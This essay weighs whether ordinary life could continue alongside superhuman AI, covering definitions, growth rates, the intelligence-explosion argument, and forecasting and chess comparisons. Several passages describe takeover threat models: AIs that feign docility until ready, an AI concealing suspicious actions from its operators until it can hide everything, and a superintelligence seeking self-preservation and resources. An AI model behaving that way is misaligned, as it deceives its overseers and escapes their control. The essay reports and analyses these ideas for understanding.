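# Could the world stay ordinary alongside superhuman AI? The case for and against

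## What would an ordinary-seeming future with superhuman AI be?

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans, either in particular fields or in nearly all cognitive work. An ordinary-seeming future with such AI is one whose work, institutions, growth rates and daily life someone from the 2020s would recognise. Machines might come to outperform people in field after field while people still hold jobs, pay taxes, quarrel with their governments and grow richer at roughly the pace their parents did. This possibility gets less attention than the extreme outcomes that most well-known predictions describe, which are extinction, permanent loss of human control, and unprecedented abundance.

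As of December 2026, AI has already taken over parts of mathematics, but everyday life looks much the same. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, with Anthropic's AI system, Claude. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, called this perhaps the most momentous event in modern mathematics, but said it would probably not change many people's lives. The writer Erik Hoel (2026), in *On the day the Riemann hypothesis fell to AI*, described taking his five-year-old son for a walk that day. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, took the proof as an alarm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him comparing it to a private company announcing that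 it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not weapons-grade but was made by a process that may generalise.

### Narrow and general

Narrow superhuman AI beats the best humans in one field or a few, while general superhuman AI does so in nearly all cognitive work. Meredith Morris and colleagues proposed a scale that rates depth and breadth of ability separately, and *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives its thresholds. A system is competent at a task if it outperforms more than half of people, expert above 90%, virtuoso above 99%, and superhuman if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players, is superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) prints a version of the scale that has AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes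 of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish among its examples of narrow superhuman AI, and lists general superhuman AI as "not yet achieved".

Ordinary life already coexists with narrow superhuman AI. Chess engines have played better than any human for about two decades, and chess players still enter tournaments, work with coaches and lead ordinary lives.

General superhuman AI is harder to define, and definitions differ in how much they require. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect far ahead of human performance in virtually every domain of interest, a definition quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, requires more. In that paper, a superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years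 on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. This report uses the word in a sense close to Bostrom's, to mean general AI well beyond the best humans in nearly every cognitive field.

The systems of late 2026 fall somewhere between a Go program and a superintelligence. Genewein and his co-authors reserve the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They consider current models superhuman in many respects but not general enough to qualify, which implies that the first AGI will be superhuman at many things from the start. Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, thinks that AGI or superintelligence, whichever label one prefers, is "certainly here", and that people still drive to work, sit in front of a computer and collect a paycheck. Much of this disagreement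 is about how broad a system's abilities must be to earn either label. It matters because the unchanged commute can show that superintelligence is compatible with ordinary life only if Smith is right that superintelligence is already here.

None of these definitions includes a claim about how superintelligence would affect the world. Genewein and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since physics and the theory of computation would limit it too, and they do not promise that it could cure ageing or restore the climate. The claim that superintelligence must remake the world therefore needs a separate argument.

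### The five worlds

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, outlines five possible futures with AI and is a useful starting point. The format comes from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible worlds that depend on how the main unsolved problem in complexity theory turns out. Aaronson and Barak assign no probabilities to their worlds, deliberately choose extreme cases, and expect that humanity could end up in a mixture of them or move from one to another.

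In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls. Costs might rise so steeply with performance that humans stay cheaper and more reliable for most jobs, and AI, like nuclear power, proves useful but falls far short of early hopes. In Futurama, AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one. Systems do much expert work at a small fraction of the cost, in some domains superhumanly, but they remain tools, and people get used to them as they got used to computers beating them at chess. AI-Dystopia rests on the same technical assumptions but turns out badly, with pervasive surveillance, mass job losses, a tiny enriched elite, and the loss of an old protection against tyranny, the ability of human subordinates to refuse orders. In Singularia, AIs improve themselves without needing human data or hardware and treat humanity as benevolent gods would. In Paperclipalypse, equally powerful AIs are hostile or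 indifferent, and humanity goes extinct as the Neanderthals did.

A flowchart accompanying the essay includes the question "Will civilization recognizably continue", which is nearly a test for an ordinary-seeming future. Futurama passes, and so do the milder forms of AI-Dystopia, since police states and steep inequality are familiar enough to a person from the 2020s. A country where most adults have no work to do would not be familiar. Aaronson and Barak point out that some people might call a given future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia. AI-Fizzle passes easily but is not relevant here, because AI in that scenario never becomes superhuman across the board. Singularia and Paperclipalypse fail.

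The map has no world in which superintelligence exists alongside ordinary life. AI in Futurama is superhuman only in some domains, and recognisable civilisation ends in both worlds that have something like a superintelligence. Aaronson's 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, comes closer. He considers AI that surpasses us as we surpass chimpanzees, yet never treats us as we have treated them. Even then, he supposes, human life might change as much in this century as it did over the last 20,000 years. That future may be safe, but nobody from the 2020s would find it familiar. Neither text argues that ordinary life alongside superintelligence is impossible. Both sketch extremes, and the gap could reflect that choice as easily as anything about AI.

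### Ordinary-seeming, middling, stable

Late 2026 looks a good deal like Futurama, in that AI proves hard theorems and people shrug. But the resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because Aaronson and Barak write that the AIs in Paperclipalypse would pretend to be docile tools like those in Futurama until the moment was right. For a while, an ordinary observer couldn't tell the two worlds apart.

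The example shows the difference between three properties that people tend to confuse when they argue about the middle ground. A period is *ordinary-seeming* if it looks ordinary to the people living in it. A whole future is *middling* if its value is well above catastrophe and well below the best attainable. An arrangement is *stable* if it survives shocks and further technical progress. The extreme form of stability is lock-in, when an arrangement of power, values or institutions becomes effectively permanent. The waiting period before a takeover is ordinary-seeming, but it is not stable because it does not last, and it is not middling because the future it belongs to is a catastrophe.

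A middling future could also look unfamiliar and keep changing. One reader of the five worlds, commenting as Malcolm S, complained that the list left out a civilisation that changes dramatically and fairly quickly into a complex mixture of good and bad, so that people could reasonably disagree about whether the change was an improvement. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) describes a similar future in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind. He expects a richer world without mass unemployment, but one in which people must rebuild every institution, from think tanks to the funding of political parties. He thinks this will take much longer than a year or two, but doubts that it will take the 40 years the United States needed to make good use of electricity. He is agnostic about whether people will do it well.

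The clearest example of stability without the other two is in the distant future. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, argues that digital people, meaning computer copies of human minds, could lead to a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation that is deeply unfamiliar to us. Such a civilisation would not seem ordinary, whether it was good or bad.

The properties can also combine in awkward ways. Philosopher Magnus Vinding's *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* argues that AI could come to dominate the world gradually, over decades or even centuries, and that values could lock in during slow growth as well as explosive growth. The economy could therefore grow at its usual rate while an irreversible change took place. Even an ordinary-seeming world that lasted forever might have to count as an existential catastrophe for philosophers who define the term as extinction or the permanent and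 drastic loss of humanity's potential, if its people could have had something enormously better and never pursued it. Others would call that world a decent result. So evidence that the world looks normal this year bears directly on only one of the three properties, and weakly if at all on the other two.

### What the growth rates mean

Economic growth is the one mark of an ordinary world that is measured in numbers. An economy that grows by a fraction *g* each year for *t* years becomes (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting size, so small differences in *g* compound into large differences in size. Fifteen years is a convenient period because it is long enough for those differences to show and short enough that most people now alive would see the end of it.

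| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 |
| 7% | 10 years | 2.8 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |

The first row is roughly the historical record. Barak notes in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025) that American gross domestic product (GDP, the yearly value of what an economy produces) has grown by about 2% per head for 150 years, after inflation, and that electrification, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet all failed to shift the trend. With population growth included, the figure is nearer 3%. Sceptics often cite this steadiness, but 2% growth sustained for 150 years is a nineteenfold rise, enough to turn the America of the 1870s into the present one. Growth at an ordinary rate eventually makes a world unrecognisable,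 so a claim that the future will seem ordinary needs a date.

The bottom of the table shows what economists call explosive growth. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses the term for growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu use the same threshold, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*. That essay adds that growth this fast, about ten times the historical rate, would be unprecedented even among poor countries catching up with rich ones.

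Published expectations span the whole range in the table and extend beyond both ends. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% in total to American GDP over ten years. Growth of 30% a year would multiply GDP almost fourteenfold in that time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15% a year, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* That would make the economy four to eight times as large after 15 years. The same brief quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advising people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s, and interprets this as growth of 100% a year.

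How much growth still counts as ordinary is a matter of judgement. Annual growth of 4.7% would feel like a long boom. At 7% the economy doubles every decade, which people lived through in Japan after the war, though Windows on Theory points out that Japan was copying existing technology, which is easier than inventing it. A tenfold rise in 15 years has no precedent in a rich country, and 30% annual growth is plainly not ordinary. Other parts of ordinary life can also disappear while growth stays modest. Cowen guesses that two-thirds of London's well-schooled, rule-following professional class are "toast" over 20 to 25 years, and his guess doesn't depend on double-digit growth.

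### How far, how fast, and for how long

People disagree about how far and how fast superhuman AI would change the world, with views ranging from explosive transformation over months to slow shifts over decades. They also disagree about whether any middle state would last once the world reached it. People can agree on much of the first question and still disagree sharply about the second.

The clearest case is a joint essay from late 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its writers came from opposite camps. *AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid takeoff to superintelligence, while *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread slowly, like electricity or the internet. Both camps agreed that AI behaves as a normal technology until strong AGI exists, by which they meant systems that do virtually everything people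 can, at least as well as top humans, and faster and cheaper. Both agreed that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They even agreed that in early 2029 the world would probably still look basically as it did when they wrote. (They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently by then, a forecast that the mathematics of 2026 has already made hard to defend.)

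Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least 50 years humans will do many jobs better than the best AI. The three *AI 2027* authors put their median dates for strong AGI at 2030, 2033 and 2035, and expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. They expect an uneventful 2026, so they can accept everything Smith and Hoel say about the commute and the afternoon walk without changing their forecast.

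## Why do many people think superhuman AI rules out the middle?

The idea that superhuman AI would push the world to an extreme is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

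Good also estimated the machine's value. He started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, or 10^17 pounds. But he was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative. He thought humanity would have a good chance of surviving indefinitely but might also become redundant. This is close to a forecast that the outcome will be either very good or very bad, though Good did not insist on it, and he also expected the machines to cause social problems and perhaps solve them. Many people have since questioned his reasoning. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from Good's paragraph, but he still called the subject an open problem in the title of its final chapter.

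Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, expected our fate to depend on a superintelligence just as the survival of gorillas now depends mostly on people. In the reconstruction of his argument on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), the first superintelligence could use its head start to gain a decisive advantage over every rival and become a "singleton", a single power that shapes the whole future of life from Earth. Its goals could be almost anything, because intelligence measures how well an agent reaches its goals and does not determine what they are. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, gives the example of a mind as able as Einstein's that aims only to count blades of grass. Whatever a superintelligence's goals, staying in operation and gathering resources would help it achieve them, and doing so would bring it into conflict with people.

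Bostrom hedged this conclusion. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a formal map of the book's reasoning, summarizes it as the claim that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, and treats the explosion itself as only a serious possibility. The best-known popular version, on the blog Wait But Why, is starker. It pictures humanity on a balance beam, with extinction on one side and immortality for the species on the other. In this picture, a species that falls off either side never climbs back, and superintelligence will probably knock us off.

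The same post cites a 2013 survey that asked AI experts about the likely effects of human-level AI. On average, they gave a 52% chance to a good or extremely good outcome, 31% to a bad or extremely bad one, and 17% to a roughly neutral one. The blogger took the 17% as a sign that experts expect something huge, but the 52% also includes middling outcomes that are good without being extremely good.

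In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Holden Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion by considering much longer periods. He thinks there is a good chance that productivity will explode by 2100, after which people or their digital descendants could settle the galaxy, and whoever ran the expansion might fix its values for billions of years. Even if this took 100,000 years, he argues, the difference would be smaller than a pixel on a chart of the galaxy's history. He thinks the various reasons it might never happen are, taken together, more likely than not to hold, but that being nearly certain of them would be as strange as the view they oppose. The 80,000 Hours podcast introduced the argument by claiming that a boring future seems coherent only to people who haven't examined it closely.

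This is a good argument against an ordinary world that lasts forever, but a weak one against an ordinary world that lasts a long time, since 100,000 years is about 4,000 generations, all of whom could go to work and pay taxes. Karnofsky also declines to say whether settling the galaxy would be good or bad, so his argument doesn't support the idea that the outcome must be one or the other.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their 2025 book of that name argues that losing control is the default result of building superhuman AI. In MIRI's *The Problem*, its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon, which leaves less than 10% for every other outcome, including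 an ordinary world. A good future would require people to first learn how to give an AI the right goals, which MIRI thinks is possible in principle but out of reach for now. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and did not consider the matter settled.

### The argument in five premises

Taken together, these writers supply the parts of a single argument, though none of them sets it out in quite this form:

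1. Intelligence keeps yielding capability far above the human level.
2. Capability converts quickly into power over the physical and social world.
3. The goals of whoever or whatever holds that power then settle the outcome.
4. Those goals are either close enough to ours for an excellent future or far enough away for a catastrophe.
5. No intermediate arrangement lasts.

The conclusion is that a world with superhuman AI ends up either excellent or catastrophic. The first two premises together imply that overwhelming power will be within reach, and the next two imply that using it leads to one of those outcomes. The fifth rules out worlds in which nobody ever takes such power. If any premise is false, the conclusion no longer follows, but the kind of middle outcome that becomes possible depends on which premise is false.

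Greater intelligence might stop bringing further benefit a little above the level of the best humans. Brundage quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, on the possibility that AI research will run into a wall of complexity that human brains already face, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having bigger brains than ours. In that case, computers would be as clever as people and have quick access to far more knowledge. Many people might still lose their jobs, but no machine would have the kind of advantage over us that we have over gorillas.

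Capability might also turn into power slowly, because even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, build factories and wait for permits. Ordinary life could then go on for decades beside machines that outthink everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page that supplements *If Anyone Builds It*, that this delay doesn't change where the world ends up if the other premises hold. But speed matters more than they allow, because MIRI's case that developers will fail relies partly on developers having little time to iterate and needing to solve many problems on the first critical try. A slow conversion would give them more time. How much that helped would depend on whether dangerous behaviour showed up early, in weaker systems, and MIRI expects that many of the relevant problems would not show up then.

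Goals determine the outcome only if someone has enough power to impose them. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage also quotes, doubts that one project could get that far ahead. He thinks "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks using many separate mental tools, so there is no single place to improve it. If power stayed spread among many people, firms and machines, then bargaining, law, competition and accident would shape the future along with anyone's goals, though it could still go badly.

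The prediction of two separate peaks depends on the premise that goals come in only two kinds. MIRI argues that training gives an AI rough substitutes for the goals its developers intended, and that these diverge from the intended goals as the AI grows more capable. For example, a taste for sugar and fat once guided people to good nutrition, and now it leads them to junk food. The example shows that training can miss its target, but it does not show that every miss is a catastrophe. Judged by reproduction, people have done rather well despite junk food and contraception, since there are eight billion of them. MIRI would answer that a superintelligence has far more ways to depart from its makers' intentions than people have to depart from what evolution selected for. Still, an AI that cared a little about people and a great deal about something else might leave us the Earth and take the rest.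 That future would be middling, and it could be very strange and permanent. The question behind Dichotomy, the claim that the value of the long-term future is very strongly bimodal whatever we do, is whether such a future would count as a near-total loss.

Finally, the world might stay in the middle because governments enforce a ceiling on AI or rival powers deter one another, so that nobody ever gains the power that the rest of the argument is about. Bostrom has argued separately that a long plateau near the present level is unlikely.

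It is easy to overrate an argument that depends on five premises. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all five together 0.9^5, or 59%. At 80% each, the figure is 33%. The remaining probability doesn't all go to the middle, because a world in which the argument fails can still end in a nuclear war or turn out extremely well for some other reason.

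Most of economists' modest forecasts are not evidence for the middle, because they do not address this argument. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares five published scenarios that range from human extinction to an intelligence explosion. It attributes the spread largely to whether forecasters anticipate AGI. AI researchers do, while economists, with a few exceptions, do not. The low estimates consider only recent models such as GPT-4, so they could be right about those models without refuting any of the five premises.

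### Normal until the end

People who accept this inference disagree about what the period before superhuman AI would look like. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so on Christiano's account the world would already be visibly strange when the most powerful systems arrived. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this prediction in writing. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to hold steady at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

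The part about growth rests on the view that institutions are what keep economies growing slowly. Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait was bureaucratic, so an AI that did the design in an hour would save almost no time. Governments that wanted to double output could open their borders and let people build houses, but they don't, and he expects them to obstruct houses built by AI as well. On this view, growth would continue at its usual pace until AI was powerful enough to bypass the institutions altogether.

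The argument for a sudden ending depends on thresholds. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to do nothing suspicious until it was certain it could hide everything, so its operators would see no gradual rise in bad behaviour to warn them. Yudkowsky expects self-improvement to have a threshold too, like a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny change in how fast neutrons multiply decides whether the reaction dies out or explodes. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the one before, less than a ten-thousandth of the original number remains after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold.

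On this version, the world's ordinary appearance now is little comfort. Someone might give even odds to two views, one that AI spreads slowly and harmlessly and the other that everything looks normal until a sudden end. Both predict ordinary growth next year, so seeing that growth shouldn't change the odds. Survival should change them slightly. If the second view implied a 10% chance of disaster within the year, surviving the year would lower that view's probability from 50% to about 47%.

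For the same reason, Yudkowsky can't cite the calm as evidence against the slow-and-harmless view. It does help him against Christiano, because each year in which AI improves sharply while economic output does not makes an early economic boom a little less likely. But the event that distinguishes Yudkowsky's forecast is everyone's death, which makes the forecast very hard to check in time, and the case for it has to rest on something other than growth figures.

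### Humans and other apes

This view comes mostly from comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans have changed the whole planet and chimpanzees have not, though the difference between their brains looks modest. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. It has no special engineering module to explain the Moon landings. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet the gap in achievement became enormous.

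In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than a tenth of the environmental impact. Natural selection favoured minds that could chip handaxes and outwit other humans, and those minds could also build nuclear power plants, an ability that had never been selected for. This took relatively few additional genes. *Foom & Doom 1* makes the related argument that the human brain proves there is a fairly simple core of general intelligence, which AI researchers have yet to find.

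Christiano replies that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful and will adopt whatever helps as soon as they can. He therefore expects usefulness to rise much more smoothly than it did between apes and people. Yudkowsky accepts that the circumstances differ but thinks the case still shows that, for some possible mind designs, a small change brings a huge gain in generality. He also argues that nothing guarantees developers will find a more gradual path first. This seems right, but it shows only that a jump can happen, not how likely one is.

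The comparison with gorillas is good evidence that intelligence can yield enormous power and leave the weaker species' survival dependent on the stronger one's choices, but it is weak evidence that those choices lead to one of two extremes. Gorillas are endangered, but they survive in parks that people have set aside for them, which is neither extinction nor a life gorillas would have chosen. Someone who expects an extreme outcome can answer that the parks are recent and may not last.

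Some popular versions take the comparison further. Wait But Why ranks minds on a staircase and supposes that we would understand a machine two steps above us no better than a chimpanzee understands a skyscraper. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, responds by quoting the writer Ramez Naam, who argues that future technologies, however vast, will still obey physics, and that people can model them with economics, game theory and information theory. Naam's point helps more with forecasting than with safety, because people may be able to describe something without being able to stop it.

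The main weakness of the comparison is that it credits the individual brain with what groups of people did over a very long time. The essay *Limits to Learning*, which draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, traces human success to an instinct for imitation: people copy what others have worked out, add a little and pass it on. Hardly anyone would invent counting alone, and Europe used Roman numerals for over a thousand years before it took up a better system from Arabic texts. European explorers starved in the Arctic, where Inuit communities knew how to hunt, dress and build shelter. The essay concludes that the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is "small to none", which goes too far, since a chimpanzee brought up among people does not learn algebra. But the history does support the weaker claim that a better brain was not enough. Our species is roughly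 300,000 years old and took up farming only about 10,000 years ago, so people with brains much like ours lived by hunting and gathering for some 97% of that time.

Humans are the only case we have of capability converting into power. The conversion took hundreds of thousands of years, and nearly all the visible change came at the end. This matters most for the premise that capability converts *quickly* into power. Yudkowsky answers that 10,000 years is very short by evolution's standards and might correspond to a month, or an hour, for AI. That scaling assumes that machines would build knowledge faster by the same factor as they build minds faster.

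Machines do have one large advantage here, because they can skip the slow part. Their developers train them on the written record of human culture, so they start with much of what people have learned about language, science and industry. It is unclear how fast they could add to that knowledge. MIRI points to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games and surpassed every human player within three days. *Limits to Learning* fairly replies that the program could play itself over and over, and every game showed it which moves won. Proofs that a computer can check provide similar feedback, which may be part of why AI has gone so far in mathematics. A new drug or factory does not, because someone has to try it in the world and wait to see whether it works.

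## Does more intelligence keep buying more results?

The argument for an extreme future assumes that intelligence keeps yielding capability far above the human level. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, questioned this in March 2026, in posts that Noah Smith quotes in a July 2026 essay republished by Asia Times. Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and thinks people wrongly picture it as something like height, which could always be greater. Smith takes this to mean that intelligence is the ability to extract information from data. Any set of data holds only so much information, so even a perfect mind would reach a limit. Chollet compares gains in intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a sphere, more polishing hardly changes it.

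Chollet thinks smart people fall a little short of the limit, and that machines will also have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he argues that people can get most of these advantages from outside tools. Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary man when talking about where to have lunch. There may not be a much better answer about lunch for a greater mind to find.

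If Chollet is right, AI could still outperform everyone, but it could never be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. The comparison with gorillas and chimpanzees holds only if the gap is roughly that large.

### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, think there are few real-world tasks in which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. In many others, they expect trained people to perform close to the irreducible error, the prediction error that even the best reasoner can't remove because the event is partly random or unmeasurable. Their main example is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at this, particularly teams with simple automated tools, and they predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

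A biased coin illustrates irreducible error. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the best possible forecast for every toss is an 80% chance of heads. Forecasts are often graded by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 when the coin lands heads and 0.64 when it lands tails, for an average of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Someone who knew nothing about the coin and always said 50% would score 0.25. A more intelligent forecaster could improve on that score, but could not average below 0.16 without new information, such as a film of the coin leaving the thumb.

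In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better data can raise the limit on forecasting accuracy, as better polling does for elections. But they argue that heavy computation doesn't help forecasting the way it helps chess, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can get nearly everything out of the data. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects that evolution on the savanna never selected for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people have reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their claim isn't about biology, since people's abilities come from their tools and training as well as their brains. This answers the objection about evolution, but it doesn't show how much room for improvement is left.

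### Chaos

In some systems, small errors grow so fast that no amount of skill can extend a forecast very far. Smith uses this idea, known as chaos, to explain why more intelligence might stop improving results even if data were unlimited. If the error in a forecast starts at *e* and doubles every fixed interval, it is *e* × 2^*n* after *n* intervals. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some tolerance *L*, so it lasts for log₂(*L*/*e*) intervals. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately therefore adds log₂(1,000) intervals, or just under ten.

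If the error doubled every two days, instruments a thousand times better would add about 20 days to the forecast. Adding 40 days would take instruments a million times better, and adding 60 would take instruments a billion times better. If the error instead grew only in proportion to time, a thousandfold improvement would make the forecast last a thousand times longer. A superintelligence could find the right equations and make full use of the measurements, but after that, each additional 20 days would still take instruments about a thousand times better.

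This limit applies to prediction, which is not always necessary. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern repeats a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Someone balancing a broom on an open palm can't predict which way it would fall in ten seconds, but they only need to see it tilt and move their hand. Anyone who can correct a system quickly and often enough needs to predict only as far as the next correction, but this doesn't help someone who can't act on the system.

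### AI against expert forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus has tested AI systems against its best human forecasters since 2024. In the spring 2026 round, ten professionals with strong records answered 99 questions, such as the price of American petrol in April. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. They competed against a team of the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. The score for each question was 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

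| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, as a share of the professionals' (typical question) |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the last row on 1 December. The difference is so small that chance alone would produce one at least as large about 93% of the time. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

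If people are near the irreducible error, the bots should stop improving once they catch up, and otherwise they should overtake people. The table fits both views so far, because the bots have only just caught up. Even the spring score had a margin of error of nearly four points either way, far larger than the change between spring and summer.

The professionals may also be using AI. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. He works with a company that builds forecasting AI, and he thinks the AI's main advantage is how much research it can do. In half an hour it can do work that would take him a week, and for one question it read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome the idea that AI improves human forecasters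 too. But their prediction was about people with *simple* tools, and if experts could keep up with AI only by using the most advanced AI themselves, the prediction would be hard to call a success.

ForecastBench, a test run by a research non-profit, offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On questions drawn from prediction markets, a system from the company Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for the AI systems having answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this weakness,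 saying that the race ended two years ago. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's current price along with each market question. By 11 August it had tested 527 forecasters, and after allowing for the number of tests, Dominus (2026) found none that reliably beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Forecasters may be near a ceiling because the price already contains nearly all the available information, or improvements on the price may exist but be too small to detect yet.

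Elections are Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, and the American midterms of November 2026 were a large test for forecasters. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, compared his own model with its competitors. Models and betting markets gave the Democrats a chance of between 84% and 98% of winning the House, which they won easily. They also won the Senate, where the two most confident models had put their chances at 82% and 79%, the two main markets at about 76%, and *The Economist* at even. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its own forecasters over 16 races, against 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket, counting the undecided Alaska race as a Democratic win. A *New York Times* analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction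 Markets?* (2026), found that for most of the campaign the markets did no better than forecasts from polls and similar indicators.

These very different methods mostly gave similar results. That would happen if the same polls limited them all, but also if forecasters read one another's numbers. *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026) reports an informal test from October in which ten chatbots read the polls and markets, and all ten predicted that the Democrats would take the Senate. Without that material, six of them picked the Republicans. On this one question, access to data mattered more than the choice of chatbot. None of these comparisons tested AI against expert forecasters, so the prediction about elections remains open.

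### How much material can skill overcome?

Handicap games measure how much skill is worth against an opponent with more resources. On 29 November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem played 31 games against Leela, an open-source chess program, which started each game without one of its rooks. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela ran on one person's home computers and played at blitz speed in up to 12 games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 18 wins for Leela, 8 draws and 5 losses. It estimates that, at this pace, Leela would be evenly matched with an international master rated about 2400 when playing without a rook, and with a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 when playing without a knight.

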